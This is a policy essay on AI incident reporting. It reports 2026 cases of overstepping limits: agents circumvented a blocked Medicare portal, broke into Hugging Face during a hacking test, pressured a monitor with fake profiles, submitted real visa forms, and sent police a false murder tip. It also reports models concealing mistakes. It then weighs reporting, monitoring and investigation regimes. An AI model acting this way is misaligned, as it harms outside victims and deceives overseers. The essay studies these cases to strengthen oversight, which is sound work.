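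In June an experimental OpenAI agent was collecting public figures on Australian health spending. When a statistics portal repeatedly rejected its requests, the agent looked for other routes and reached non-public files, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, which relays a Reuters report. The portal belonged to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It held totals, not individual patients' records. Accounts differ on how far the agent got. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* mentions three government websites, and UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* mentions Services Australia and three other systems.

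In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and had setup errors. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, had a similar accident. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the institute revealed on 4 August that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a hacking test. One agent reportedly tried to put malicious code into a public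 software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

Anthropic disclosed two less dramatic cases on 9 October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) counts 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the department processed.

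In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. But the instructions did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and left the name and contact fields blank. The website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

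Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it disclosed in October "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agent did much the same at the Australian portal. These agents acted without being hijacked by criminals, so checks for malicious users would have missed the behaviour.

### How long each case took to surface

For several of these events only the month is public, so some of the lags are ranges.

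| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September | After 10 September | 1 to 3 months | 10 to 40 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days from the start | At most 1 day to say whose agents they were |
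| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | About 23 July | By 30 July, if before publication | 30 July | Up to nearly 4 months | At most 7 days, if before publication |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | At most about 5 months, including the notification lag | Included in the previous figure |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |

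The dates of the attack on Hugging Face and of OpenAI's discovery come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The 23 July date for Anthropic's discovery is inferred from a follow-up letter in which Rep. Casar's office asks whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before then. The dates for the false tip come from the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

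Hugging Face was the only victim in the table that clearly noticed the problem before the developer did. It is a technology company with its own security staff, and it disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Philadelphia police found the false tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. The spam filter had kept the tip from detectives but had not alerted anyone that an AI model was filling in police forms.

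Anthropic may also have needed another company's incident to prompt its search. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on an article about incident reporting, claimed that Anthropic was not looking at its logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic seems to have found its own breaches two days later, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it.

Philadelphia police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. The telephone call or email informing them about the tip came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of those days. A law requiring Anthropic to tell the police on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by nine days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the rest.

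In the Medicare case, OpenAI also sent its first notice to the wrong place, a public inbox for reports of software flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, did not receive an alert until 15 September. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government formally heard of the breach. Governments that set notification deadlines also need to tell companies whom to contact, because a deadline does little good if nobody reads the notice.

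### Why monitoring after release would have missed them

All these agents were in training or testing when they caused trouble. Monitoring that began only when a model went on sale would have missed the experimental ones. It could also have missed Haiku 4.5, which customers had been using for months, because the false tip came from Anthropic's own automated test rather than a customer's session.

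Anthropic argues that developers have to test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. That is true, and if the tests were banned, customers would be the ones to find out. But Philadelphia's police and Hugging Face did not know they were part of an experiment, unlike people in a drug trial, who agree to take part. A test that can reach the internet therefore needs the same kind of monitoring as a released product, including a record of outgoing connections and someone to read it.

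It is unclear whether Anthropic's tests had this kind of monitoring. Casar and his colleagues asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the security company Irregular had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. They had asked on 10 August whether anyone saw anomalous activity, and they complained that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. Nobody was killed or injured in any of these cases, so California's reporting law probably did not require the companies to report them either.

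### What companies and governments did next

Between August and early December, companies, legislators and governments proposed or adopted several new arrangements. None of those in this table put a new, enforceable reporting duty on developers.

| Arrangement | Does it bind developers? | Who receives reports | Who investigates | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI Findings Exchange, August | No, it is a draft for voluntary members | The exchange and the organisations affected | The member, after which the exchange looks for recurring faults | The final rules, and who decides what to publish |
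| OpenAI's disclosure scheme, September | No, OpenAI runs it voluntarily | OpenAI's safety staff, then the public in selected cases | OpenAI | A deadline for complex cases |
| Senator Markey's bill | Only if Congress passes it | A federal board would collect evidence | The same board | Whether it passes, and which incidents it covers |
| White House accord, September | No, companies signed voluntarily | Each company's directors review compliance | Internal staff and an external auditor | Minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
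| Super Intelligence Force's demand, October | No new rule supports it | Federal officials | Not yet specified | The reporting process and any penalties |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October | No | The three agencies | The developer | How many developers will follow them |
| Australia's 18 recommendations, November | Not until they become standards or law | The Australian government | A new regulator would evaluate models | The deadline and penalties |

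### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The first organised proposal came from industry on 4 August, when the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Hugging Face had just been a victim of an AI agent incident, and CrowdStrike had caused the worldwide computer outage of 2024. The contributors belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

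Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. Reportable incidents include an AI system entering another organisation's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it should not be there. Members would also have to report certain near misses. An incident would be reportable even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation, an explanation that would otherwise excuse many accidents in testing.

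The draft sets four deadlines:

- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow.
- They describe their corrections within 90 days.

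If these rules had applied to the false murder tip, with the deadline counted from when Anthropic found it on Monday 28 September, the company's first report would have been due on Friday 2 October, three business days before it told the police. But Anthropic might not have had to report at all, because a definition built around hacking can easily miss an agent that lies through a public channel. The model used a form that was open to everyone, which is hard to describe as unauthorised access, and it revealed nothing confidential.

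Members would also have to preserve the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the software that surrounds an agent and passes on its actions to a flight recorder. Cybersecurity experts could examine the software's records after an accident and recommend protections to the whole industry.

The drafters modeled SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots but left out two of that system's main features. One is protection from punishment. SAFE gives no formal legal protection to a company that discloses its own mistakes, although Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies. Security companies already share warnings about attacks, which gives his optimism some basis. But a developer that reports a break-in by its own agent may be describing grounds for a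 lawsuit, which is a much bigger admission than a bank makes when it passes on a criminal's email address.

The other missing feature is a neutral public body. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina, argues that pilots trust the aviation reporting system because NASA neither regulates them nor competes with them. Accascina, a pilot, once reported himself to NASA after misunderstanding a garbled radio message and crossing the edge of restricted airspace. Under the SAFE draft, companies would run the exchange and government agencies could attend only as observers. Accascina wants individual reports kept confidential but the lessons published by default, and he objects to letting the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe.

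Flores made a tougher criticism in the comments below the article. Air traffic controllers can see many violations on radar, so a pilot who doesn't report one may still get caught. Outsiders have no similar way to observe AI agents and depend on what the developer volunteers. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record.

That record may also lack the most important cases, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft came out, though their agents had prompted it. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

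### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

In September, OpenAI instead announced a scheme for publishing its own reports of what it calls misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It released six reports from the previous six months. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* lists cases in which models concealed mistakes, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, and passed files to other agents without authorisation.

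Any employee can flag a possible incident. Investigators then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether OpenAI should publish it. They assign each case to one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation | None |

The third track includes cases in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, so the incidents most likely to have harmed people outside it have no timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have been put on this track. OpenAI has a fair reason to take longer over complicated cases, since an early account may be wrong or reveal a flaw that others could exploit. But it could tell the victim immediately and publish later, as the SAFE draft proposes.

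OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Other developers can still use them to decide what to test for. Anthropic also plans to report more unintended actions as it finds them.

### Senator Markey's investigation board

So far the developers have mostly investigated themselves, sometimes with help from METR. Anthropic has committed to working with METR on an independent review of its breaches. An invited reviewer may well be rigorous, but it depends on the company for access. Members of Congress who write letters cannot compel replies.

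Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has proposed a federal Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with the power to subpoena witnesses. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would also look for weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Its subpoena power and appointment process would avoid two weaknesses of the earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power and whose members were all removed by a departmental memo.

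Which incidents the board could review would depend on how it interpreted its remit. According to SC Media, it would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The Medicare portal belonged to Australia, Hugging Face is a private company, and the Philadelphia tip line belongs to a city. The visa forms went to a federal website, but the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. A board that interpreted its remit narrowly might have found that none of these cases qualified, while one that included every escape from a test environment could have examined most of them.

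### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the accord commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an external audit and a review by each company's board of directors. Trump called the standards "morally binding". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says the accord seems to have no legal force.

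It became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports these dates from the White House's statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for checking that models do not access systems in unexpected ways |
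| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The second commitment addresses what went wrong in the summer, but the published milestones include no deadline for telling an outside organisation that an agent has entered its systems. The companies will also hire their own auditors. Manufacturers hired Underwriters Laboratories to test their products too, but a shopkeeper could look for its approval and an insurer could refuse cover without it. The accord gives nobody outside the companies a comparable way to act on a bad audit.

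The United States also agreed on an incident channel with China, Reuters reported in late September after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. The channel was part of a wider dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. It could matter if an agent from one country damaged systems in the other and the damage looked like a deliberate attack. But the channel connects the two governments, so each would still have to find out from its own companies what had happened.

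### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within days of Anthropic's report on the visa forms and the false tip, the task force's leaders told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. They warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

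No new rule backed the warning. The Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and other dual-use fields, and control of the models.

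A day later NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for training and testing agents. Hoefer explains that these define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a conventional cybersecurity incident, but one event can be both. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

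The visa applications fit the definition well, as Hoefer points out, because the model had instructions to use a practice copy but crossed into a live government process. The false tip is a less clear case. Nobody told the model to lie to the police, but its instructions did not clearly forbid submitting the form. If only breaches of explicit limits count, a developer could reduce its number of control incidents by giving its agents vaguer instructions.

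The definition also excludes cases in which an attacker mainly directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. To classify an incident, an investigator therefore has to know what the agent read before it acted. This is one reason the practices for developers include keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes. They also set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

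In November the Force reportedly tried to ease companies' fear that regulators would use incident reports against them. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* cites an unnamed administration official who said the Force advised federal agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Emergent sells software and also publishes news, so its article is weak evidence for the exact terms.

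If the account is right, the Force went from threats to leniency in about a month. The change makes some sense, because the government cannot punish a failure to report that it never discovers. But advice to agencies does not stop states or private citizens from suing. It is also unclear whether incidents reported during the 12 months would stay protected after that period ends. A company's lawyers would want to know that before letting engineers write frankly.

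The Force is also less separate from enforcement than NASA is. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices.

### Australia's 18 recommendations

Australia moved furthest towards a compulsory system. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to open their models to evaluation and tell the government immediately when the models go rogue.

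The recommendations themselves are more cautious than that suggests. UA.News, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that the review asked the government to consider mandatory reporting within set periods. 24-ore notes that some recommendations need further study before they can become law. The government will also consider six duties for AI companies:

- keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
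- identifying and managing serious risks
- promptly telling the government about incidents
- allowing independent assessments of models
- publishing their safety frameworks
- responding when standards and rules change

The first of these covers development as well as use, so Australia's rules could apply to training and testing, where the year's known accidents happened.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently. National standards due by the end of 2026 are to specify how companies must notify the government. The review also called for guidance on how agencies should report incidents to senior officials, which might have prevented OpenAI's message from sitting in a public inbox for five days. Services Australia has permanently shut down the portal and is moving its public data to another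 site.

How quickly companies will have to report is still undecided. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, a report that arrives after several days may help investigators but be too late to protect other organisations with the same flaw.

The government also has to decide how to punish companies without discouraging them from reporting. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the June breach, which Albanese described as minor. The federal police did not investigate because they had no formal report of a crime, and HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. The review therefore recommended that officials consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to developers that did not take reasonable precautions.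 On its own, this offence would give developers a strong reason not to report accidents. The government expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, but it has not decided how much, or whether a company that took months to notice an incident and then reported it quickly would qualify.

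## What a comparable system for advanced AI would require

Governments that want to monitor AI systems have to decide which older tools to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and argues that differences between two technologies can be as instructive as similarities. If a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI, it is useful to know why. The same applies to comparisons with power grids, aircraft, medicines, cars and computer networks.

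| Property of AI | Older tools it weakens | Older tools it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| One model serves millions of people at once | Waiting for individual reports, because a fault can reach everyone before the first complaint | Sequential testing, because cases build up within hours |
| Developers change it often | Long safety studies and yearly retests, which may describe a version nobody uses any more | Staged rollouts and rollbacks, which compare one version with the next |
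| It acts at machine speed | Emergency teams and reporting deadlines measured in days | Automatic protection, such as load shedding on the grid |
| It may not repeat a failure on request | Flaw reports that must include steps to reproduce the problem | Flight recorders |
| People misuse it deliberately | Accident rates, because attackers change their methods | Private disclosure of flaws and limits on who sees a warning |
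| Its developer may be unable to recall it | Recalls and groundings | Testing before release, and public lists of flaws for anyone who runs a copy |

The first property can make detection fast. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in a million sessions, and an update doubles the rate. To detect the increase, the sequential test that analysts use for vaccines would typically need about 19 cases, when 9 would be expected at the old rate. A service with 100 million sessions a day would normally have 100 of these mistakes daily, so after the update it would have enough data in about two hours. But the test works only if software can recognise each mistake.

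Failures that don't reliably recur are hard to investigate, but investigators can rerun a model on the same task thousands of times, whereas they can't repeat an aircraft crash. If a model fails on average once in 500 attempts, an investigator with the exact version and inputs needs about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that engineers can patch a security flaw, while AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A developer that claims to have fixed such a failure should therefore report the failure rate before and after the fix.

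Deliberate misuse and open models set firmer limits on what monitoring can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the 20 was rated adequate against a capable state running a model itself. Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards inside it, though a hosting company's controls may survive. These are mostly one researcher's judgements (a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but it is hard to dispute that monitoring can do a lot about accidents with hosted models and much less about a hostile government or a criminal with a private copy.

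### Three designs for collecting reports

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides. They describe any reporting system by seven choices, and on these NASA's system for pilots has little in common with California's AI law.

| Choice | NASA's system for pilots | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
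| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots and other aviation workers, to an agency that does not regulate them | Frontier developers, to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential, then destroyed | Known to the state, withheld from the public |
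| What follows | Alerts and a public database | A yearly summary |

Wei and Heim found few reporting systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite choices, such as granting immunity to people who report or penalizing them. They suggest separate systems, such as a confidential channel for employees and a public complaints line that can lead to an audit.

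Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems and recommend starting with a short, clear list of severe events that developers must report. Everyone else could report voluntarily, and regulators would revise the list as they learned. A long list at the start could make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. They acknowledge that a list of catastrophes may direct scarce staff towards speculative harms and away from existing ones such as bias.

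Dixon and Frase propose collecting compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals, and reports from the public. A central authority would set the minimum contents of a report, and each agency could add questions for its own field. They want a common minimum because American states adopted a national list of serious hospital errors in different ways, so nobody could combine the results.

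All three designs deal mainly with collecting and using reports. Older industries learned that they also needed automatic protection, data on use and the authority to stop a dangerous system, and a system for AI agents needs these too.

| Part | What exists | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and exposure data | EU developers notify the authorities of their most capable models | A list of widely used agents, their permissions and how much people use them | Regulators, with counts from developers and hosting companies |
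| Records | Companies' own logs | A common format, a minimum storage time and a route for outsiders | Standards bodies, and one public contact point |
| Severity scale | Different triggers and deadlines in each law | A shared scale that covers intrusions without injuries | Legislators |
| Near-miss channel | Company schemes and a draft industry exchange | Legal protection and a neutral recipient | A public body that does not regulate AI |
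| Independent investigator | Reviewers whom developers invite | A legal right to see logs and run models | A permanent body created by law |
| Authority to restrict | General powers over products and exports | Narrow restrictions, thresholds set in advance and quick appeals | Existing regulators, with new powers where needed |
| Exercises and foreign contacts | Computer emergency teams and a new US–China channel | Regular rehearsals of an agent failure | Cybersecurity agencies |

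### Measuring use without reading conversations

A register would list each widely used system, its current version, the company responsible, the actions the system can take without a person's approval, and how much people use it. Gailmard and colleagues name the lack of usage figures as a limitation of their proposal.

A register could miss some capable models if it decided what to include by the computing power used in training, as many AI laws do. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari notes that a model can become more capable after training if it makes repeated attempts at a task or reasons for longer. A capability that takes 10^26 training calculations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that does more work on each answer.

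*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses thresholds based on impact instead, like the EU's stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. For agents, a register should also take account of permissions, because a less capable model that can move money may do more damage than a much more capable one that can only chat with users.

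Developers disclose very little about how their models are used. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, they scored an average of 15% for disclosing their models' downstream impact, the lowest score in any area. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models could publish counts of downloads, queries or users. These counts would cover some use of open models.

Governments could go further and demand continuous access to usage data. The best argument for this is that a regulator who sees only companies' reports cannot find what the companies have missed. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip, although the evidence was in its own records. Companies also have little reason to search for harms that would lose them customers.

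The argument against it is just as serious. An agency that can search people's conversations for poisoners can use the same tool to search for dissidents, and later governments would inherit that tool. Some people would stop asking for help they need. Ansari also points out that monitoring individual requests affects privacy far more directly than monitoring training does, and that the law on monitoring requests lags behind the technology.

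Distributed queries, which the FDA uses for health records, are a middle option. A regulator could send developers a program that counts how many payments a certain version of their AI system made last week and how many of those payments customers disputed. The companies would run it and return the totals, leaving out any total for a group so small that it could identify someone. An auditor would have to check samples of the underlying records, since a company could return false figures. The regulator would also need to know what to ask.

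Records of agents' actions are less sensitive than conversations. A monthly count of payments, deletions and logins does not reveal anyone's health or politics. Regulators could therefore receive these counts routinely and reserve special queries for suspected problems.

### Who should report, and how quickly

When an agent causes harm, the developer knows which version of the model was running, the company that deployed it knows what it had permission to do, and the victim knows what went wrong, so a good system collects reports from all three. For collisions between aircraft and wildlife, the FAA draws on one main reporting system and at least ten others. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA learned of 91% of these collisions.

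People who have problems with a product usually complain to the seller and rarely to the government. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had had such problems, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. A business that loses money through an AI agent will therefore probably complain to the seller, and the developer may never hear about it. A law could require sellers to pass on serious complaints.

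Outsiders such as the Philadelphia police have no seller to complain to. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the right agency. A similar contact point for AI could give outsiders somewhere to report problems and help developers reach the victims of their systems. OpenAI's first warning to Australia, for example, went to a public inbox for reports of software flaws.

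Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that a legal duty covers only the failures legislators imagined and encourages brief reports written by lawyers, whereas people who report by choice may explain why something went wrong. A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance either. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low reporting rates for vaccine reactions even where the law requires reports.

Supporters of compulsory reporting reply that the companies with the most to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the pilots' system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Wei and Heim also cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

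The evidence favours requiring reports of severe events and providing a voluntary channel for the rest. The duty to report needs careful wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. An AI law that required a report only after an injury would similarly exempt most of the agent intrusions of 2026.

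Deadlines should depend on whether the harm is still spreading as well as on how bad it is. Dixon and Frase list American deadlines for computer incidents that range from one hour for federal agencies to 36 hours for banks and 72 for credit unions. A scale for AI might look like this:

| Situation | Example | First notice after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is continuing | An agent is sending unauthorised payments | 1 hour |
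| Serious event, now contained | An agent entered a hospital's records and has stopped | 24 hours |
| Limited harm, now contained | An agent deleted one customer's files | 15 days |
| Near miss | A spending limit blocked a wrong payment | Voluntary |

A company cannot explain a complex failure within an hour, so its first notice should only have to identify the system, its version, the apparent effect and someone to call. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting of this kind for severe incidents, with the causes reported later.

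### Near misses and legal protection

Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. AI agents could produce far more near misses than any staff could review, so software would have to group the routine ones, such as blocked payments, so that people could study the unusual ones.

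Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected early proposals for AI incident reporting. One, by Shrishak (2023), says that near-miss reports should be voluntary, confidential and easy to file, and that reporters should receive limited immunity from fines. Shrishak also wants reporters to get proof that they filed, as American pilots do. The collection includes a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories developing advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to the authorities and to each other. Agreeing to this in principle is easier than doing it, however, because a company that reports bears the embarrassment alone while its competitors share the benefit.

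Legal protection is meant to make people more willing to report incidents. In a survey of health-care workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

Opponents argue that protection helps developers rather than the people their systems harm. Someone harmed by an AI system may have no evidence except what the developer recorded. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public, and immunity could give them another way to do it. Unlike a pilot, a developer may also have profited from its mistake.

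These positions can be partly reconciled, because a law can protect the report without protecting the facts it describes, as Moran's bill in Congress would. But the company would have to keep its original logs for a fixed period, or it could report a failure and then delete the evidence. Gailmard and colleagues would also limit protection to companies that report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent. With these conditions, immunity for near misses seems justified by the information gained. Immunity is harder to justify after someone has been hurt, because the public then has a stronger interest in punishment and the event is more likely to come to light without a report.

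Individual employees should be able to use the channel too, because they may know about a danger that their managers would prefer to ignore. Wei and Heim note that some of the FAA's reporting programmes work in partnership with unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A neutral recipient would have to earn employees' trust without a union's help.

### Who should run the system

An industry body would have the expertise, could change its rules quickly and work across borders, and would not depend on one government's budget. The American AI Safety Institute had $10 million for 2024, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in a single developer, Anthropic. Public bodies can also disappear suddenly, as the Cyber Safety Review Board effectively did when its members lost their seats.

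But an industry body cannot compel companies that refuse to join. Its members also share an interest in playing down faults that might lead to regulation, and people harmed by AI agents have no vote in it. A public body can represent those people and demand evidence.

Sending every report to a regulator would create another problem. Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. It therefore makes sense to divide the reporting. Companies can exchange technical warnings among themselves, as banks do. A public body with no power to punish can receive reports of near misses, and regulators can receive the compulsory reports.

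Serious cases need an investigator separate from all of these. Dixon and Frase suggest that an AI system's equivalent of a flight recorder could save a snapshot of the model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. The investigator would also need to run the version that failed, so developers would have to keep old versions for a time. Stolen weights would be very valuable, so investigators could work on the developer's servers, with an outside expert checking that they had the right model.

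### Stopping a system, and practising for it

Gailmard and colleagues point out that the FDA, NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission already have powers to recall products or penalise companies, and that these powers cover AI products in each agency's field. But a general-purpose agent may not belong to any one field. Broader powers can be too blunt. For example, the export controls on Claude Fable 5 cut off every customer.

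A narrower power would let a regulator disable one tool, such as the ability to make payments, and leave the rest of the system running. Regulators and companies should agree in advance on the thresholds that trigger it, just as grid operators know they have 30 minutes to recover from the loss of a line. An emergency order could lapse after, say, three days unless an independent reviewer had seen the evidence and heard from the developer. The thresholds would need regular revision, since a limit that suits an agent used by thousands of people may be too loose for one used by millions.

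The people involved also need practice. Every two years NERC runs an exercise in which North American grid operators respond to a simulated attack. In June 2024 CISA rehearsed an AI security incident with companies and other agencies, but an exercise about an AI agent that makes a mistake while using valid permissions would test different skills. Such an exercise should include banks and hospitals as well as developers, and participants should try to reach a foreign counterpart outside working hours.

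Cross-border cooperation will probably start small. Hatz describes Ding's research on nuclear safety, which found that countries need close cooperation and a lot of trust before they can share complex safety technology, because sharing it may reveal secrets. Rival governments could start by exchanging a telephone number and facts that reveal little, such as which addresses an agent is using and whether its developer has stopped it.

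### Whether reporting is worth the cost

One objection is that all this would add paperwork without making anyone safer. In the United States, 22 federal agencies already have at least 45 requirements for reporting computer incidents, some of them duplicates. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA's planned reporting system will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits will probably be much larger, but the estimates they rely on for the cost of cyber incidents vary widely. Wei and Heim say they have not done a full cost-benefit analysis, and that other measures might achieve the same goals better.

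An agency can also fail to learn from the reports it receives. NHTSA had complaints about GM's ignition switch for a decade before the recall. An AI agency with thousands of reports and a dozen staff could easily repeat that failure.

Another objection is that courts and existing regulators are enough. Courts can award damages and order companies to produce internal documents, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. A drug regulator understands hospitals far better than a new AI agency would. Gailmard and colleagues favour using existing powers where possible, as do Bommasani and colleagues.

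Courts are poorly suited to early warning, however. A lawsuit usually begins after the harm and can take years, and a settlement may keep the facts secret. A near miss leaves no victim who could sue. Existing regulators can act only on what they know, and an AI agent that enters a private company's computers may fall outside the authority of all of them. These gaps justify a contact point, a channel for reporting near misses and an investigator, but they do not require a large new regulator for all AI.

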